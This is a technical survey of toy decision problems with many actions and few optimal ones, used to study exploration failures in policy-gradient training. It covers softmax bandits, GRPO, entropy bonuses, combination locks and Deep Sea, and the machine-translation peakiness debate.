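# Toy Decision Problems with Very Many Actions and Few Optimal Ones as Tests of Exploration in Policy-Gradient Training

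## Background: bandits, softmax policies and failure to explore

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trying actions and receiving a numerical reward for each one. It is now a standard late stage in training large language models. For example, a model attempts a mathematics problem several times, a checker marks each attempt right or wrong, and training makes the right attempts more likely. Training can reinforce only what the model has tried, and when good answers are very rare, the model may never try one. Researchers call this the problem of exploration.

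One way to study failure to explore is to build a small synthetic decision problem with many options and only a few good ones. The best-known recent example has 100,000 options, of which one to fifteen are optimal. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (Shen, 2025) used it to explain why a common aid to exploration helps language models so little. In a toy problem, the experimenter can vary the number of optimal options while keeping everything else the same, which is impossible in a real task, where nobody can even count the responses that would earn full reward.

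### Bandits and softmax policies

The simplest decision problem is the bandit, named after the slot machine. The learner chooses one action and receives a reward, and the problem ends. A Markov decision process (MDP) adds states. Each action leads to a new state, where the learner chooses again. A bandit is therefore an MDP with one state and one step.

The learner's policy is its probability distribution over actions. Most toy problems use a tabular softmax policy, in which every action a has its own adjustable number, the logit θ(a), and shares nothing with the other actions. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

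π(a) = exp(θ(a)) / Σ exp(θ(b)), where the sum runs over all actions b.

A softmax policy has three actions with logits 0, 1.61 and 4.54. Their exponentials are about 1, 5 and 94, so their probabilities are 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94. If their rewards are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, the policy earns 0.149 on average, because it picks the worst action 94% of the time. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) uses these rewards and probabilities as an example of a bad starting policy.

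### Text as a decision problem

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. This can be treated as an MDP in which the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. Each action adds its token to the end of the text, which gives the new state. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that all the randomness then lies in the policy, and that the reward typically arrives only when the response is complete. The possible actions are the tokens in the model's vocabulary, and Meta's Llama 3 has 128,000 of them.

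Because no reward arrives before the response is complete, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Back to Basics* for the simpler view that the whole response is one action and the problem is a bandit. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, this bandit has more than 10 to the power 500 actions even if responses are just 100 tokens long.

Neither count is a good guide to how hard the problem is for a trained model. Ahmadian and colleagues observe that pretraining concentrates the probability on a few tokens at each step, however large the vocabulary is. The sparsity of optimal actions is their share of all actions, while the initial success probability p is the chance that one sample from the initial policy is optimal. The two are equal in a toy problem that starts from a uniform policy, so ten optimal actions among 100,000 give p = 0.0001. In a language model they can differ by many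 orders of magnitude. A language model also has no separate logit for each response. Tabular toy problems therefore leave out an effect of its shared weights, which is that an update favouring one response also changes the probabilities of others.

### The gradient for one logit

Policy-gradient methods adjust the logits in the direction that raises the average reward, J = Σ π(b) r(b). The derivation takes two lines. When the logit of action a rises slightly, the probability of a changes at the rate π(a)(1 − π(a)), and the probability of every other action b changes at the rate −π(a)π(b). Multiply each rate by the action's reward, add them up, and the result is

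∂J/∂θ(a) = π(a) × (r(a) − J).

The term in brackets is the advantage, the action's reward minus the average reward. In the three-action example, the best action has an advantage of 0.851 and a probability of 0.01, so its gradient is about 0.0085. The second-best action has a smaller advantage, 0.751, but five times the probability, so its gradient is about 0.0376. The second-best action's logit therefore rises more than four times as fast as the best action's.

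The factor π(a) makes learning slow for rare actions. Suppose one action has a reward of 1, thousands of others have a reward of 0 and each hold a small share of the remaining probability, and the step size is 1. The good action's probability doubles in about seven updates if it starts at 0.1, but takes about 5,000 if it starts at 0.0001. Both figures use the exact gradient, so sampling noise does not affect them.

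A small gradient therefore does not mean that the policy is near its best. Mei and colleagues give an example with rewards of 5, 4 and 4, where the best action has probability 2ε and the other two share the rest almost equally. For ε = 0.0001, the policy earns almost one point less than it could, yet the gradient's length is below 0.0003.

### REINFORCE and GRPO

In practice nobody can compute the exact gradient for a language model, since that would take the reward of every possible response. The methods in use estimate it from samples. The original one is REINFORCE, which Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, described for small neural networks. The learner samples an action a, receives a reward r, and changes each parameter by

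step size × (r − b) × the derivative of ln π(a) with respect to that parameter,

where b is a baseline, often a running average of past rewards. For a softmax policy the derivative is 1 − π(a) for the sampled action's own logit and −π(c) for the logit of any other action c. Williams proved that these updates on average follow the exact gradient, provided the baseline does not depend on the action just sampled.

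Individual updates can differ greatly from their average. Suppose again that a good action has probability 0.0001, with rewards of 1 and 0, a baseline of 0 and a step size of 1. The exact gradient raises the action's logit by 0.0001 at every update. With one sample per update, REINFORCE leaves the logit unchanged in an average of 9,999 out of 10,000 updates and raises it by almost 1 in the other.

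Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, takes its baseline from a group of attempts at the same problem. The advantage of attempt i is

A(i) = (r(i) − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

*DeepSeekMath* used a group size of 64. If only one of the 64 attempts succeeds, it receives an advantage of about 7.9 and each failure receives about −0.13. The full method also limits how far one round of updates can move the policy and penalises drift from the original model.

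Now suppose all 64 attempts fail. The rewards and their mean are all 0, so every advantage is 0 and the rewards produce no update. The same happens when all 64 succeed, because every reward equals the mean of 1. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) calls such problems "zero-variance prompts". They are common. In *Knapsack RL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open mathematics model, with eight attempts per problem. The share of problems on which every attempt failed peaked near 95 percent early in training, and the share of samples that contributed to an update stayed below 60 percent throughout.

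*DAPO* (2025), a widely used variant of GRPO, discards such groups and keeps sampling until the batch contains only problems with mixed results. This makes each update less noisy, but the model still gets no training signal from problems it never solves.

A group of 64 failures contains information, because it rules out up to 64 answers. A search that kept a record of failed answers could avoid repeating them. With a single optimal action among 100,000 and uniform guessing, this would halve the average number of guesses and guarantee that the search ends. GRPO keeps no such record, and after a group of failures it samples the next group from the same distribution.

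### How long until the first success

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of N independent attempts contains at least one success with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N.

For a fixed policy, this is also pass@N, the usual measure of whether any of N attempts is correct. GRPO also needs a failure in the group, so Li and colleagues give the chance of a non-zero update as 1 − p^N − (1 − p)^N. When successes are rare, the extra term p^N is negligible.

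The expected wait for the first group with a success is one divided by this chance. When Np is well below 1, it comes to about

1/(Np) updates.

For p = 0.0001 and N = 64, a group has a 0.64 percent chance of containing a success, and the first success takes about 156 updates on average, or some 10,000 attempts. Half of all runs have a success by update 109, but one in twenty has had none after 468. Two experimenters who stop at update 150 could therefore report opposite results from the same set-up by chance.

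Li and colleagues require a usable group to contain at least one success and one failure. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the expected number of attempts needed is 1/p + 1/(1 − p) − 1. At p = 0.01 this is about 100, and a 90 percent chance of getting a usable group requires 229 attempts. The groups of eight in their measurements are far too small for such a problem.

The waiting-time formula assumes that p stays constant until the first success. This is exactly true under GRPO when rewards are only 0 or 1, there is a single problem, and the objective has no other term, because groups of failures do not change the policy. The assumption fails with partial credit, an entropy bonus, or training on several problems with shared weights.

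### The entropy bonus

The entropy of a policy, H = −Σ π(a) ln π(a), measures how random it is. Entropy is 0 when one action has all the probability and highest when all actions are equally likely, where it equals the logarithm of the number of actions. The three-action policy above has an entropy of 0.25, compared with a maximum of 1.10. An entropy bonus rewards randomness by adding λH to the average reward, where the coefficient λ sets the bonus's weight.

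Mei and colleagues show that, with the bonus added, the optimal policy is the softmax of the rewards divided by λ, which does not earn the highest expected reward. With rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 and λ = 0.1, this policy chooses the best action with probability 0.73 and the second-best with probability 0.27, so its expected reward is 0.973 instead of 1.

The bonus also guides exploration without regard to past results. It depends only on the current probabilities, so an action that has failed a thousand times counts the same as an untried one of equal probability. Mei and colleagues make the related point that this kind of exploration takes no account of what the learner is uncertain about. They value the bonus mainly because it speeds up optimisation.

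When every attempt in a group fails, the bonus may be the only thing still changing the policy, and it pushes the policy towards uniform. Whether this helps depends on how likely the policy already is to choose an optimal action. Suppose a pretrained model gives a probability of 0.0001 to the single optimal action among 100,000. A uniform policy would give it 0.00001, so a bonus strong enough to make the policy uniform would multiply the expected number of attempts needed to find that action by ten.

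### Three failures that look alike

An exploration failure occurs when training settles on worse actions because it sampled the better ones too rarely or reinforced them too weakly. The term covers several mechanisms, and a fix for one may not work for another.

Exploration fails most plainly when the learner never samples the optimal action. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) gives an example in which a language model must find a passcode of three colours. When the code was green-blue-red, the untrained model already succeeded in 60 percent of its attempts, and GRPO with groups of 16 raised this to 100 percent within eight updates. When the code was red-red-green, groups of 256 contained no success, and the measured success rate stayed at zero. The number of possible codes was the same in both cases, but the model gave the second code a lower probability, and a better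 update rule cannot help when no sampled attempt succeeds.

A policy can also sample a successful action and still raise its probability too little. In a group of 64 with one success, and with a step size of 1, GRPO raises the logit of the successful action by about 0.12. Its probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.000113, and the expected wait for the next success falls from 156 updates to 138. If each wait is 12 percent shorter than the one before, the action takes roughly 1,300 updates to become common. A run that ends at update 500 will probably have sampled the action several times, but its probability will still be very low.

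This problem is worse in language models for two reasons. First, *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) shows that when only one response in a group succeeds, the part of the update that comes from success depends on that response alone, so its incidental features aren't averaged out. This hardly matters in a one-step toy problem, where the success identifies the right action exactly, but in a response of several hundred tokens, many may have had nothing to do with the correct answer. Second, GRPO uses clipping, which limits how far an action's probability can move in one round. *DAPO* calculates that with the usual setting of 20 percent, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while a token at 0.9 can rise to near certainty.

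The remaining mechanism is lock-in, in which probability concentrates on a worse action before the best action's probability has grown much. This happens in the three-action example even with the exact gradient. Mei and colleagues found that the policy first concentrates on the action worth 0.9 and takes more than 7,000 updates to move off it. When they swapped the starting probabilities of the two better actions, the policy was close to optimal after 100 updates.

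Sampling also makes the outcome depend on chance. In a 2026 toy model with three actions, the alignment research group Geodesic started many runs from the same policy. The runs ended at different policies, depending on which rewarding action the first few samples happened to favour. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, traced a similar effect to the baseline. They gave a two-armed bandit rewards of 1 and 0 and set the baseline at −1, so even the arm with reward 0 had a positive advantage whenever the learner pulled it. Depending on the step size, 5, 14 or 22 percent of runs settled on that arm.

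Chung and colleagues proved that lock-in can last forever under natural policy gradient, a variant that divides each update by the probability of the sampled action. For ordinary policy gradient, they proved a convergence result in the two-armed case, and Geodesic notes that in its model the exact gradient always reaches the best action eventually. Lock-in is therefore a delay for a tabular softmax policy under the exact gradient, though this distinction may not matter in practice when the training budget is fixed.

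Lock-in can't begin before the first success if every suboptimal action has a reward of 0 and the baseline is the group mean, because the rewards then don't make any of those actions more likely. If some suboptimal actions earn partial credit, the rewards can make them more likely, which lowers p, the probability of sampling an optimal action. A drop in p from 0.0001 to 0.00001 lengthens the wait for the first success from 156 updates to more than 1,500, and the learner then never samples an action it would otherwise have found late.

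These mechanisms often look the same in a plot of average reward, because each can make the reward level off too low. To distinguish them, the experimenter has to log how often training sampled an optimal action and what probability the policy gave it. If the count is zero, the problem is sampling. If the count keeps growing but the probability hardly changes, that suggests weak reinforcement. If the probability falls while the average reward rises, that indicates lock-in.

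## Forerunners: many-armed bandits and combination locks

Problems with few good actions long predate language-model training. By the 1990s, statisticians were studying bandits with more actions than anyone could try, and reinforcement-learning researchers have long used multi-step puzzles in which only one sequence of choices earns the reward. Random guessing does equally badly on both, but a method that solves the puzzles easily may do little better than guessing on the bandits.

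### More actions than trials

The bandit literature calls an action an arm. Berry, Chen and colleagues (1997), in *Bandit Problems With Infinitely Many Arms*, assumed infinitely many arms, each with a fixed probability of success drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Since the learner can never try every arm, it has to decide when one is good enough to keep. They suggested applications to prospecting for gold and testing drugs on one patient at a time.

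The simplest rule is to repeat an action until it fails and then discard it. Over T trials, this rule fails about 1/ln T of the time. Berry and colleagues found a better rule, in which the learner follows the simple one until some action succeeds √T times in a row, then keeps that action for all remaining trials. If the learner reaches its √T-th action first, it goes back to whichever action has done best so far. The expected share of failures is then at most 2/√T, and for large T no strategy can do better than √(2/T). With 10,000 trials, the simple rule fails about 10 percent of the time and the better rule at most 2 percent, while the lower limit for any strategy is 1.4 percent.

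Wang, Audibert and Munos (2008), in *Algorithms for Infinitely Many-Armed Bandits*, dropped the assumption of a uniform distribution. In their model, the chance that a new action comes within ε of the best possible reward is of order ε^β, so good actions are rarer when β is larger. Ignoring constants, one new action in 100 comes within 0.01 of the best when β = 1, and one in 10,000 when β = 2. They measured performance by regret, which is the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best action. They proved that every strategy's regret grows at least as fast as T^(β/(1+β)).

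Their own strategy picks a limited number of actions at random, then uses an upper confidence bound to choose only among them. It always tries the action whose average reward could plausibly be highest given the results so far, which favours actions that have been tried less. Deciding how many to pick is hard because, as Carpentier and Valko explain in *Simple regret for infinitely many armed bandits*, a small set allows accurate comparisons, while a large one is more likely to contain a good action. This conflict comes from noisy rewards. If a checker always gives the same response the same mark, one trial is enough to learn that response's value, and the only problem left is to find a good one.

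### The ratio of all actions to optimal ones

Zhu and Nowak (2020), in *On Regret with Multiple Best Arms*, studied bandits with n actions, of which m are equally good and better than the rest. They argued that the difficulty depends on the ratio n/m, because a random selection of about n/m actions has a fair chance of including an optimal one. They expressed the difficulty as an exponent α, the smallest number for which n/m ≤ 2T^α. If the learner knows α, the lowest worst-case regret it can guarantee grows as

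T^((1+α)/2),

leaving out logarithmic factors. Up to a constant, this equals √(T × n/m), so having ten times as many optimal actions cuts the regret by a factor of about three.

In a problem with n = 100,000 actions, of which m = 10 are optimal, the ratio n/m is 10,000. Zhu and Nowak show that the probability of finding no optimal action among k picked at random is at most exp(−mk/n). This bound is 37 percent for 10,000 actions and 5 percent for 30,000. With a single optimal action, the learner would have to pick 95,000 to reduce the probability to 5 percent. Over a million trials, the example with 10 optimal actions has α = 0.62, and the formula gives a regret of about 71,000, or 0.07 per trial. With a single optimal action, α rises to 0.78 and the regret to about 224,000. Because the formula omits constants, the comparison between the two regrets is more reliable than either number.

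A learner that guesses uniformly succeeds with probability p = m/n on each guess, so it needs n/m guesses on average, or 10,000 in the example. If rewards are free of noise, remembering failed guesses lowers this average only to 9,091, a saving of 9 percent, compared with half when only one action is optimal.

In practice the learner doesn't know m. Zhu and Nowak proved that no strategy can then achieve the best rate for every m at once. They also proved that a learner can come within logarithmic factors of that rate if it knows the best action's expected reward, which lets it measure how much reward it is still losing. In a task with a right-or-wrong checker, the best reward is known to be 1, but GRPO doesn't use this because it compares attempts only with one another.

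Zhu and Nowak simulated 20,000 actions over 50,000 trials, with a success rate of 90 percent for the best actions and 10 to 50 percent for the others. On the harder versions, exploration failed in an earlier method that looks for an action in the top fraction. It settled on an action with a 50 percent success rate and lost 0.4 per trial from then on. They also used reader ratings of 10,025 captions from a *New Yorker* cartoon contest and counted 54 captions as best. A standard algorithm that begins by trying every caption eventually found a best one, but with over seven times the regret of their best-performing method.

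*Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) extends Zhu and Nowak's results to problems in which the set of optimal actions changes with the context, as it does in language-model training, where each prompt has its own correct responses.

### Combination locks, chains and Deep Sea

A combination lock makes success rare with only two actions. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) describes a version in which the learner starts at one end of a chain of states. The good action moves it to the next state, and the bad action ends the episode (one run through the problem). Only the good action in the last state earns a reward. If the chain has N steps (N here is not the GRPO group size), choosing actions uniformly at random succeeds with probability 2^−N.

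Other versions add smaller rewards that can distract the learner. *Space-sampled Value Decay* (2026) uses RiverSwim, a chain of six states representing a river. Swimming left, with the current, always works and gives a reward of 5 at the near end. Swimming right has only a 35 percent chance of progress in most states, but gives a reward of 10,000 at the far end. *PC-PG* (2020) uses two locks side by side, with rewards of 5 and 2, so a learner that opens the lock with the smaller reward must still go back and try the other.

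The most widely used version is Deep Sea, part of the Behaviour Suite (bsuite), a set of small diagnostic tests from DeepMind. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) describes it as an N × N grid. The learner starts in the top-left corner and drops one row per step, moving left or right. Each move right gives a reward of −0.01/N and each move left gives 0. Moving right at every step earns an extra reward of 1, so the best path has a total reward of 0.99. Always going left gives 0, and every other path gives a slightly negative total. Choosing actions uniformly at random finds the extra reward with probability 2^−N. The action that moves the learner right is chosen at random for each cell and stays fixed throughout training. Without this shuffling, a network that happened to prefer the same action everywhere could solve the task by accident.

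The small penalty for moving right can outweigh the expected reward. Under uniform play, moving right in the first cell incurs a penalty of 0.01/N and gives a 2^−(N−1) chance of earning the reward. For N = 10, the expected gain is about twice the penalty. From N = 12 upwards the penalty is larger, so the exact policy gradient for a uniform policy makes the correct first move less likely. At N = 17 the penalty is 38 times the expected gain. This is how lock-in can begin before the first success when suboptimal actions earn different rewards.

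### Wide problems and long problems

Success is rare in a many-armed bandit because a single step offers many actions, and in a combination lock because the agent must choose correctly at many steps, even with few actions at each. With one optimal action among 100,000, uniform play succeeds with probability 0.00001. Seventeen binary choices give 131,072 possible sequences and a similar probability of 0.0000076. The table compares the bandit with a 17-step chain that gives a reward of 1 at the end and 0 elsewhere. Both start from a uniform tabular softmax policy and use GRPO groups of 64 and a step size of 1.

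| | 100,000 actions, one step | Two actions, 17 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one attempt succeeds | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 131,072 |
| Average wait for the first success | 1,563 updates | 2,048 updates |
| Logits in the policy | 100,000 | 34 |
| Growth in success probability from the first success | 1.13 times | about 2.8 times |
| Average attempts if the learner remembers what failed | about 50,000 | 9.5 |

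The two problems are about equally hard for GRPO until the first success. They differ afterwards because a success in the chain raises the probability of the good action at all 17 steps, and these increases multiply. The chain loses this advantage if the implementation divides each attempt's update by its length, which reduces the growth to only 1.06 times. This division, which has no effect in a one-step problem, can therefore determine how quickly GRPO learns a long one.

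The last row of the table shows the value of partial progress. In the chain, a learner can see how far it got, so each failure identifies one wrong action and the learner needs at most 18 attempts, whereas a failure in the bandit rules out only one action in 100,000. Practising on shorter locks first has a similar benefit. *TorsionNet* (2020) calculates that random exploration needs on the order of 2^T attempts for a lock of length T, but only about AT³ if it works up through all the shorter ones, where A is the number of actions. GRPO with a reward only at the end does not use partial progress, since an attempt that fails at step 17 scores the same as one that fails at step 1.

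Remembering visited states helps a lot in Deep Sea because different paths pass through the same cells. With N = 17, the 131,072 paths pass through only 153 cells, so a learner that keeps a record has just 306 cell-action pairs to test. Policy-gradient methods don't keep such a record by default, but can use one. *PC-PG* keeps a set of earlier policies that together cover the states already reached, and uses it to direct exploration elsewhere. In its experiment, this set covered both locks almost evenly.

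A learner can also use value estimates, which predict the future reward from each state. Once it has found the reward, it can mark the last state as valuable, then the state before it, and so on back to the start. The same calculation can guide the search before any reward appears. UCB-VI, which *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* analyses, adds a bonus for actions it has rarely tried and passes that bonus back to earlier states, so the learner will cross familiar states to reach an unfamiliar one. The regret of such methods grows only polynomially with the numbers of states, actions and steps, while uniform exploration needs about 2^N episodes. A one-step bandit has no earlier states, so a learner cannot pass values or bonuses back in this way.

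Text generation takes many steps, but it lacks much of the structure that makes locks easy for these methods. The state is the entire text so far, so two different texts never lead to the same state. With two possible tokens and 17 steps, there are 131,071 states in which the model has to choose a token, compared with 153 in Deep Sea. If the checker marks only the finished response, the learner also can't see when a wrong token has led to a dead end. A learner that treated every text separately would have to search the responses one by one, as in the wide problem.

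A language model can do better to the extent that what it learns about one text carries over to others. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) proves a version of this. Under extra assumptions about the model's internal representation, exploring over several turns makes the computing time depend on how well the model covers good individual tokens rather than on how well it covers whole responses. However, recognising related states is an obstacle. *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with Mu-Resets* (2026) builds a lock in which the same underlying state can appear in an enormous number of forms, and shows that learning remains inefficient even when the learner can restart from other states.

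### What the benchmarks rank

Researchers built these tasks mainly to separate algorithms that track their own uncertainty from those that explore by acting at random. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) contrasts "dithering", or random deviation from the apparently best action, with deep exploration, in which a learner takes several unrewarding steps to reach a state where it can learn something. The paper's method randomly draws one set of value estimates from those that fit the data so far and acts on it, which lets the learner pursue a promising but untested path.

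The bsuite results fit this division. Osband, Doron and colleagues compared three learners: DQN, which estimates values and picks a random action 5 percent of the time; an actor-critic, which combines a policy gradient with value estimates; and Bootstrapped DQN, which trains several value networks and uses their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. Only Bootstrapped DQN did well on Deep Sea, and it needed at least ten networks for the large grids. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) found that soft Q-learning, a value-based method that rewards entropy, also failed to explore large grids, while methods that estimate uncertainty did well. This agrees with the earlier point that an entropy bonus does not account for what the learner has already tried.

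Deep Sea is much less useful for comparing policy-gradient methods. The bsuite test uses grid sizes from 10 to 50 and allows 10,000 episodes. At size 20, uniformly random play has less than a 1 percent chance of finding the reward in those episodes. A better baseline or a different group size can't help if no attempt succeeds. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) describes the same problem on a chain, where the sampled gradients are zero. A test for comparing these methods has to make success rare but still likely to occur within the budget.

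These tasks also leave out pretraining. The bsuite learners start without any knowledge of the task, and Deep Sea shuffles its actions to prevent lucky guesses. A pretrained policy could start with almost any chance of success. On a 17-step lock, a policy that gives the right action a probability of 0.9 at every step succeeds in 17 percent of attempts, while one that gives it 0.3 succeeds about once in 770 million. *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (2025) later tested agents built on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 on a three-digit lock, but these agents had to explore by reasoning about earlier attempts, without any weight updates.

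Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, note a similar gap in theory. Most guarantees for policy-gradient methods either assume a uniform start or cannot rule out a poor result from a good pretrained model. Huang and colleagues measure the starting point by response coverage, the average over prompts of one divided by the probability of an optimal response. For a uniform policy on a single prompt, this equals Zhu and Nowak's n/m. Unlike n/m, it can change during training. They construct a bandit in which the initial policy chooses an optimal response with probability at least 1/6, yet REINFORCE drives that probability close to zero while the average reward rises. Deep Sea and the locks cannot reveal this failure in a learner that starts from uniform play, because success is already rare before training begins.

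## 2019 to 2021: a 30,715-token softmax and the dispute over machine translation

In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem built a toy problem to investigate why reinforcement learning seemed to improve machine translation. Their problem starts from the output of a trained model, whereas Deep Sea and the combination locks start from an untrained learner.

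Researchers at the time first trained translation systems on source sentences paired with human reference translations, and many then added a round of REINFORCE or a similar method, often with BLEU as the reward. BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many words and short phrases it shares with the reference. Choshen and colleagues doubted that the reward explained the gains. A pretrained model puts most of its probability on a few tokens, so reinforcement learning mostly samples those tokens and may make them more likely even when a less likely token would be better. They called this growing concentration of probability the peakiness effect.

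### The simulation

The policy is a tabular softmax over 30,715 tokens, the word-piece vocabulary of Choshen and colleagues' translation system. One token is the target. They took the starting logits from a real translation model, which they ran on a standard set of news sentences. This gave them 1,000 sets of logits, each from a point where the model chose its next token.

These starting points are far from uniform. Their entropy averaged about 3, roughly as random as an equal choice among 20 tokens, while a uniform policy over all 30,715 tokens has an entropy of 10.3. The target is always one action in 30,715, but the initial chance of choosing it depends on where the model ranked it.

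The target token earns a reward of 2, the ten tokens that were most likely at the start earn 1, and all others earn 0. This setup is meant to represent a decent but imperfect model. The rewards have no noise, and the learner subtracts no baseline, so no sampled token receives a negative reward.

Each of 100 runs lasted 50,000 updates, and longer runs went to a million. Choshen and colleagues chose a million as a rough estimate of real training, which samples about 100,000 tokens in each of 30 rounds, or three million in total. The pretrained model already ranks the target first for about two thirds of these, leaving about a million for which it does not. They set the step size to 0.1 because no smaller value improved the expected reward. Typical step sizes in translation were near 0.0001.

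The target became the most likely token within 100,000 updates only if it had started in second place. If it started below fourth, its probability barely increased even after a million updates. The average entropy fell from 3 to about 0.001 in 100,000 updates, and much of the concentration happened in the first few hundred.

The entropy figure helps to explain why the target did not recover later. In a policy with an entropy of 0.001, all tokens except the most likely one share at most about 0.0001 of the probability. Suppose the most likely token has a reward of 1 and the target holds that entire remainder. With a step size of 0.1, the exact gradient would need about 50,000 updates to make the two tokens equally likely, or about 500,000 if the target held a tenth of the remainder. This is the same lock-in as in the three-action example, but with a realistic starting policy.

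### Why constant rewards make a policy more peaked

The rewards in these runs favour the ten most likely tokens over the other 30,000 or so, so the gradient should concentrate some probability on those ten. Choshen and colleagues therefore ran a control in which every token earned a reward of 1, so there was nothing to learn. They made a single REINFORCE update to each of 10,000 starting distributions. The most likely token gained probability far more often than it lost it, and the average entropy fell from 2.9 to 2.85.

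This is surprising because the expected update is zero. With a constant reward of 1, no baseline and step size η, REINFORCE raises the logit of a given token c by η(1 − π(c)) with probability π(c) and lowers it by ηπ(c) with probability 1 − π(c), so the changes cancel in expectation.

Take three tokens, A, B and C, with probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, a reward of 1 for each, and a step size of 0.1:

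| Sampled token | Chance | Probability of A after the update |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0.805 |
| B | 15% | 0.776 |
| C | 5% | 0.785 |

Four in five updates make A more likely, but the less frequent decreases are larger, so its average probability stays at 0.800. A peaked policy will therefore produce mostly upward steps for its most likely token even if it does not become more peaked on average. This makes the count of upward steps in the control weak evidence for the peakiness effect.

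The fall in average entropy is better evidence, although its size is puzzling. *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (Wang, Steeves and Liu, 2026) shows that a constant reward has no first-order effect on average entropy when the samples come from the policy itself. The remaining effect grows roughly with the square of the step size. For example, 18 equally likely tokens have an entropy of 2.89, close to the average in the control. One update lowers it by 0.047 with a step size of 1, but by 0.0003 with a step size of 0.1. Choshen and colleagues do not state the step size for this control. If they sampled from the exact policy, a drop of 0.05 suggests a step size nearer to 1 than to the 0.1 used in the main runs.

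Over many updates, noise alone can make one token dominant. Whichever token the learner samples becomes more likely, so the learner samples it more often. The policy also changes more slowly as it approaches certainty. When a token has a probability of 0.999, sampling it again raises its logit by only 0.0001, and the learner rarely samples anything else. A run therefore passes quickly through mixed policies and stays longer near deterministic ones. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) compares this noise to genetic drift, in which chance can make one variant of a gene take over a population.

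Later toy problems show the same drift among equally good actions. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) analyses a bandit with several equally good arms and finds that REINFORCE drifts towards one of them. In *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026), three tokens are correct and start with equal probability, but GRPO still makes one of them dominant. GRPO subtracts a group baseline, so a baseline does not prevent the drift when incorrect tokens receive less reward.

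Subtracting a baseline of 1 from every reward removes the noise in the constant-reward control, because every update becomes zero. A baseline also helps when the rewards differ. Suppose C in the table is now the target, with a reward of 2, while A and B still earn 1. The average reward is 1.05. Without a baseline, C loses probability whenever the learner samples A, which is 80 percent of the time. With a baseline of 1.05, sampling A slightly lowers A and raises C, so C loses probability only when the learner samples B, which is 15 percent of the time. The baseline doesn't change the expected change in the logits, but it makes their path much steadier.

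Chung and colleagues observed the practical effect in a bandit with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. They ran ordinary policy gradient 40 times with each of several baselines, always starting from a uniform policy. All runs reached the best action by the end of training, except some with the lowest baseline. For natural policy gradient, *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) attributes the benefit of an average-reward baseline to less aggressive updates. The variance of the updates is unbounded with or without the baseline.

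### From the toy to a translation system

Choshen and colleagues also trained a full German-to-English system with REINFORCE. Training sampled one token at a time, and the reward was the expected BLEU score after that token, estimated from 20 sampled completions. Test-set BLEU rose from 30.31 to 30.73, and the average entropy of the next-token distribution fell from 3.45 to 2.82.

The changes in rank resembled those in the simulation. Training moved some reference tokens from second place to first but had little consistent effect on the other top ranks. Of the reference tokens that the pretrained model did not rank first, about half started in fourth place or lower, and targets that started that low barely moved in the simulation.

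They then trained again with a constant reward of 1, and the score rose to 30.72, almost the same gain as with the BLEU reward. They concluded that peaking alone might account for at least part of the gain, and that reinforcement learning was likely to improve a translation model only where it was already nearly correct. A similar question arose years later about language models. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) confirmed that random rewards improved Qwen models on a narrow set of prompts.

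In Choshen and colleagues' simulation, REINFORCE converged faster when the rewards were centred on zero, but in their translation system, subtracting a constant to centre the rewards prevented learning altogether. They took this as a sign that the earlier gain had not come from the reward. Something else in the set-up could also have kept the system from using the reward, in which case the result would be weak evidence about how reinforcement learning performs with better settings.

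They also tested Minimum Risk Training (MRT), a popular alternative that compares several samples and shifts probability among them, so that tokens outside the sample do not lose probability. With 20 samples per update, MRT caused only a little peaking in the simulation, but it still struggled to lift targets that began in third place or lower.

### The reply

In *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) tested the conclusions drawn from the toy problem on real German-to-English translation systems. They argued that the earlier work had neglected two standard tools, baselines and control over how widely the learner explores.

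Their main change was to separate in-domain from cross-domain tests. In the in-domain test, the model had already been trained on the same 159,000 sentence pairs from TED talks that were used to compute the rewards. In the cross-domain test, it had been trained on 3.9 million pairs from other sources and had to adapt to the talks. During reinforcement learning it received only BLEU rewards for its own translations, not the references. If a model has already learned all it can from a dataset, even an ideal reward will improve it very little, so the in-domain test alone cannot show whether the reward matters.

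They ran each variant three times. The table gives average BLEU scores on the talks, with translations produced by a search that keeps the five best partial translations at each step. The last column shows how much the average probability of the most likely token grew in the cross-domain test.

| Training | In-domain BLEU | Cross-domain BLEU | Growth of likeliest token |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained model) | 34.12 | 20.35 | – |
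| Constant reward of 1 | 34.13 | 20.35 | 115% |
| Plain BLEU reward | 34.24 | 22.62 | 89% |
| BLEU rescaled to run from −0.5 to 0.5 | 34.30 | 23.50 | 88% |
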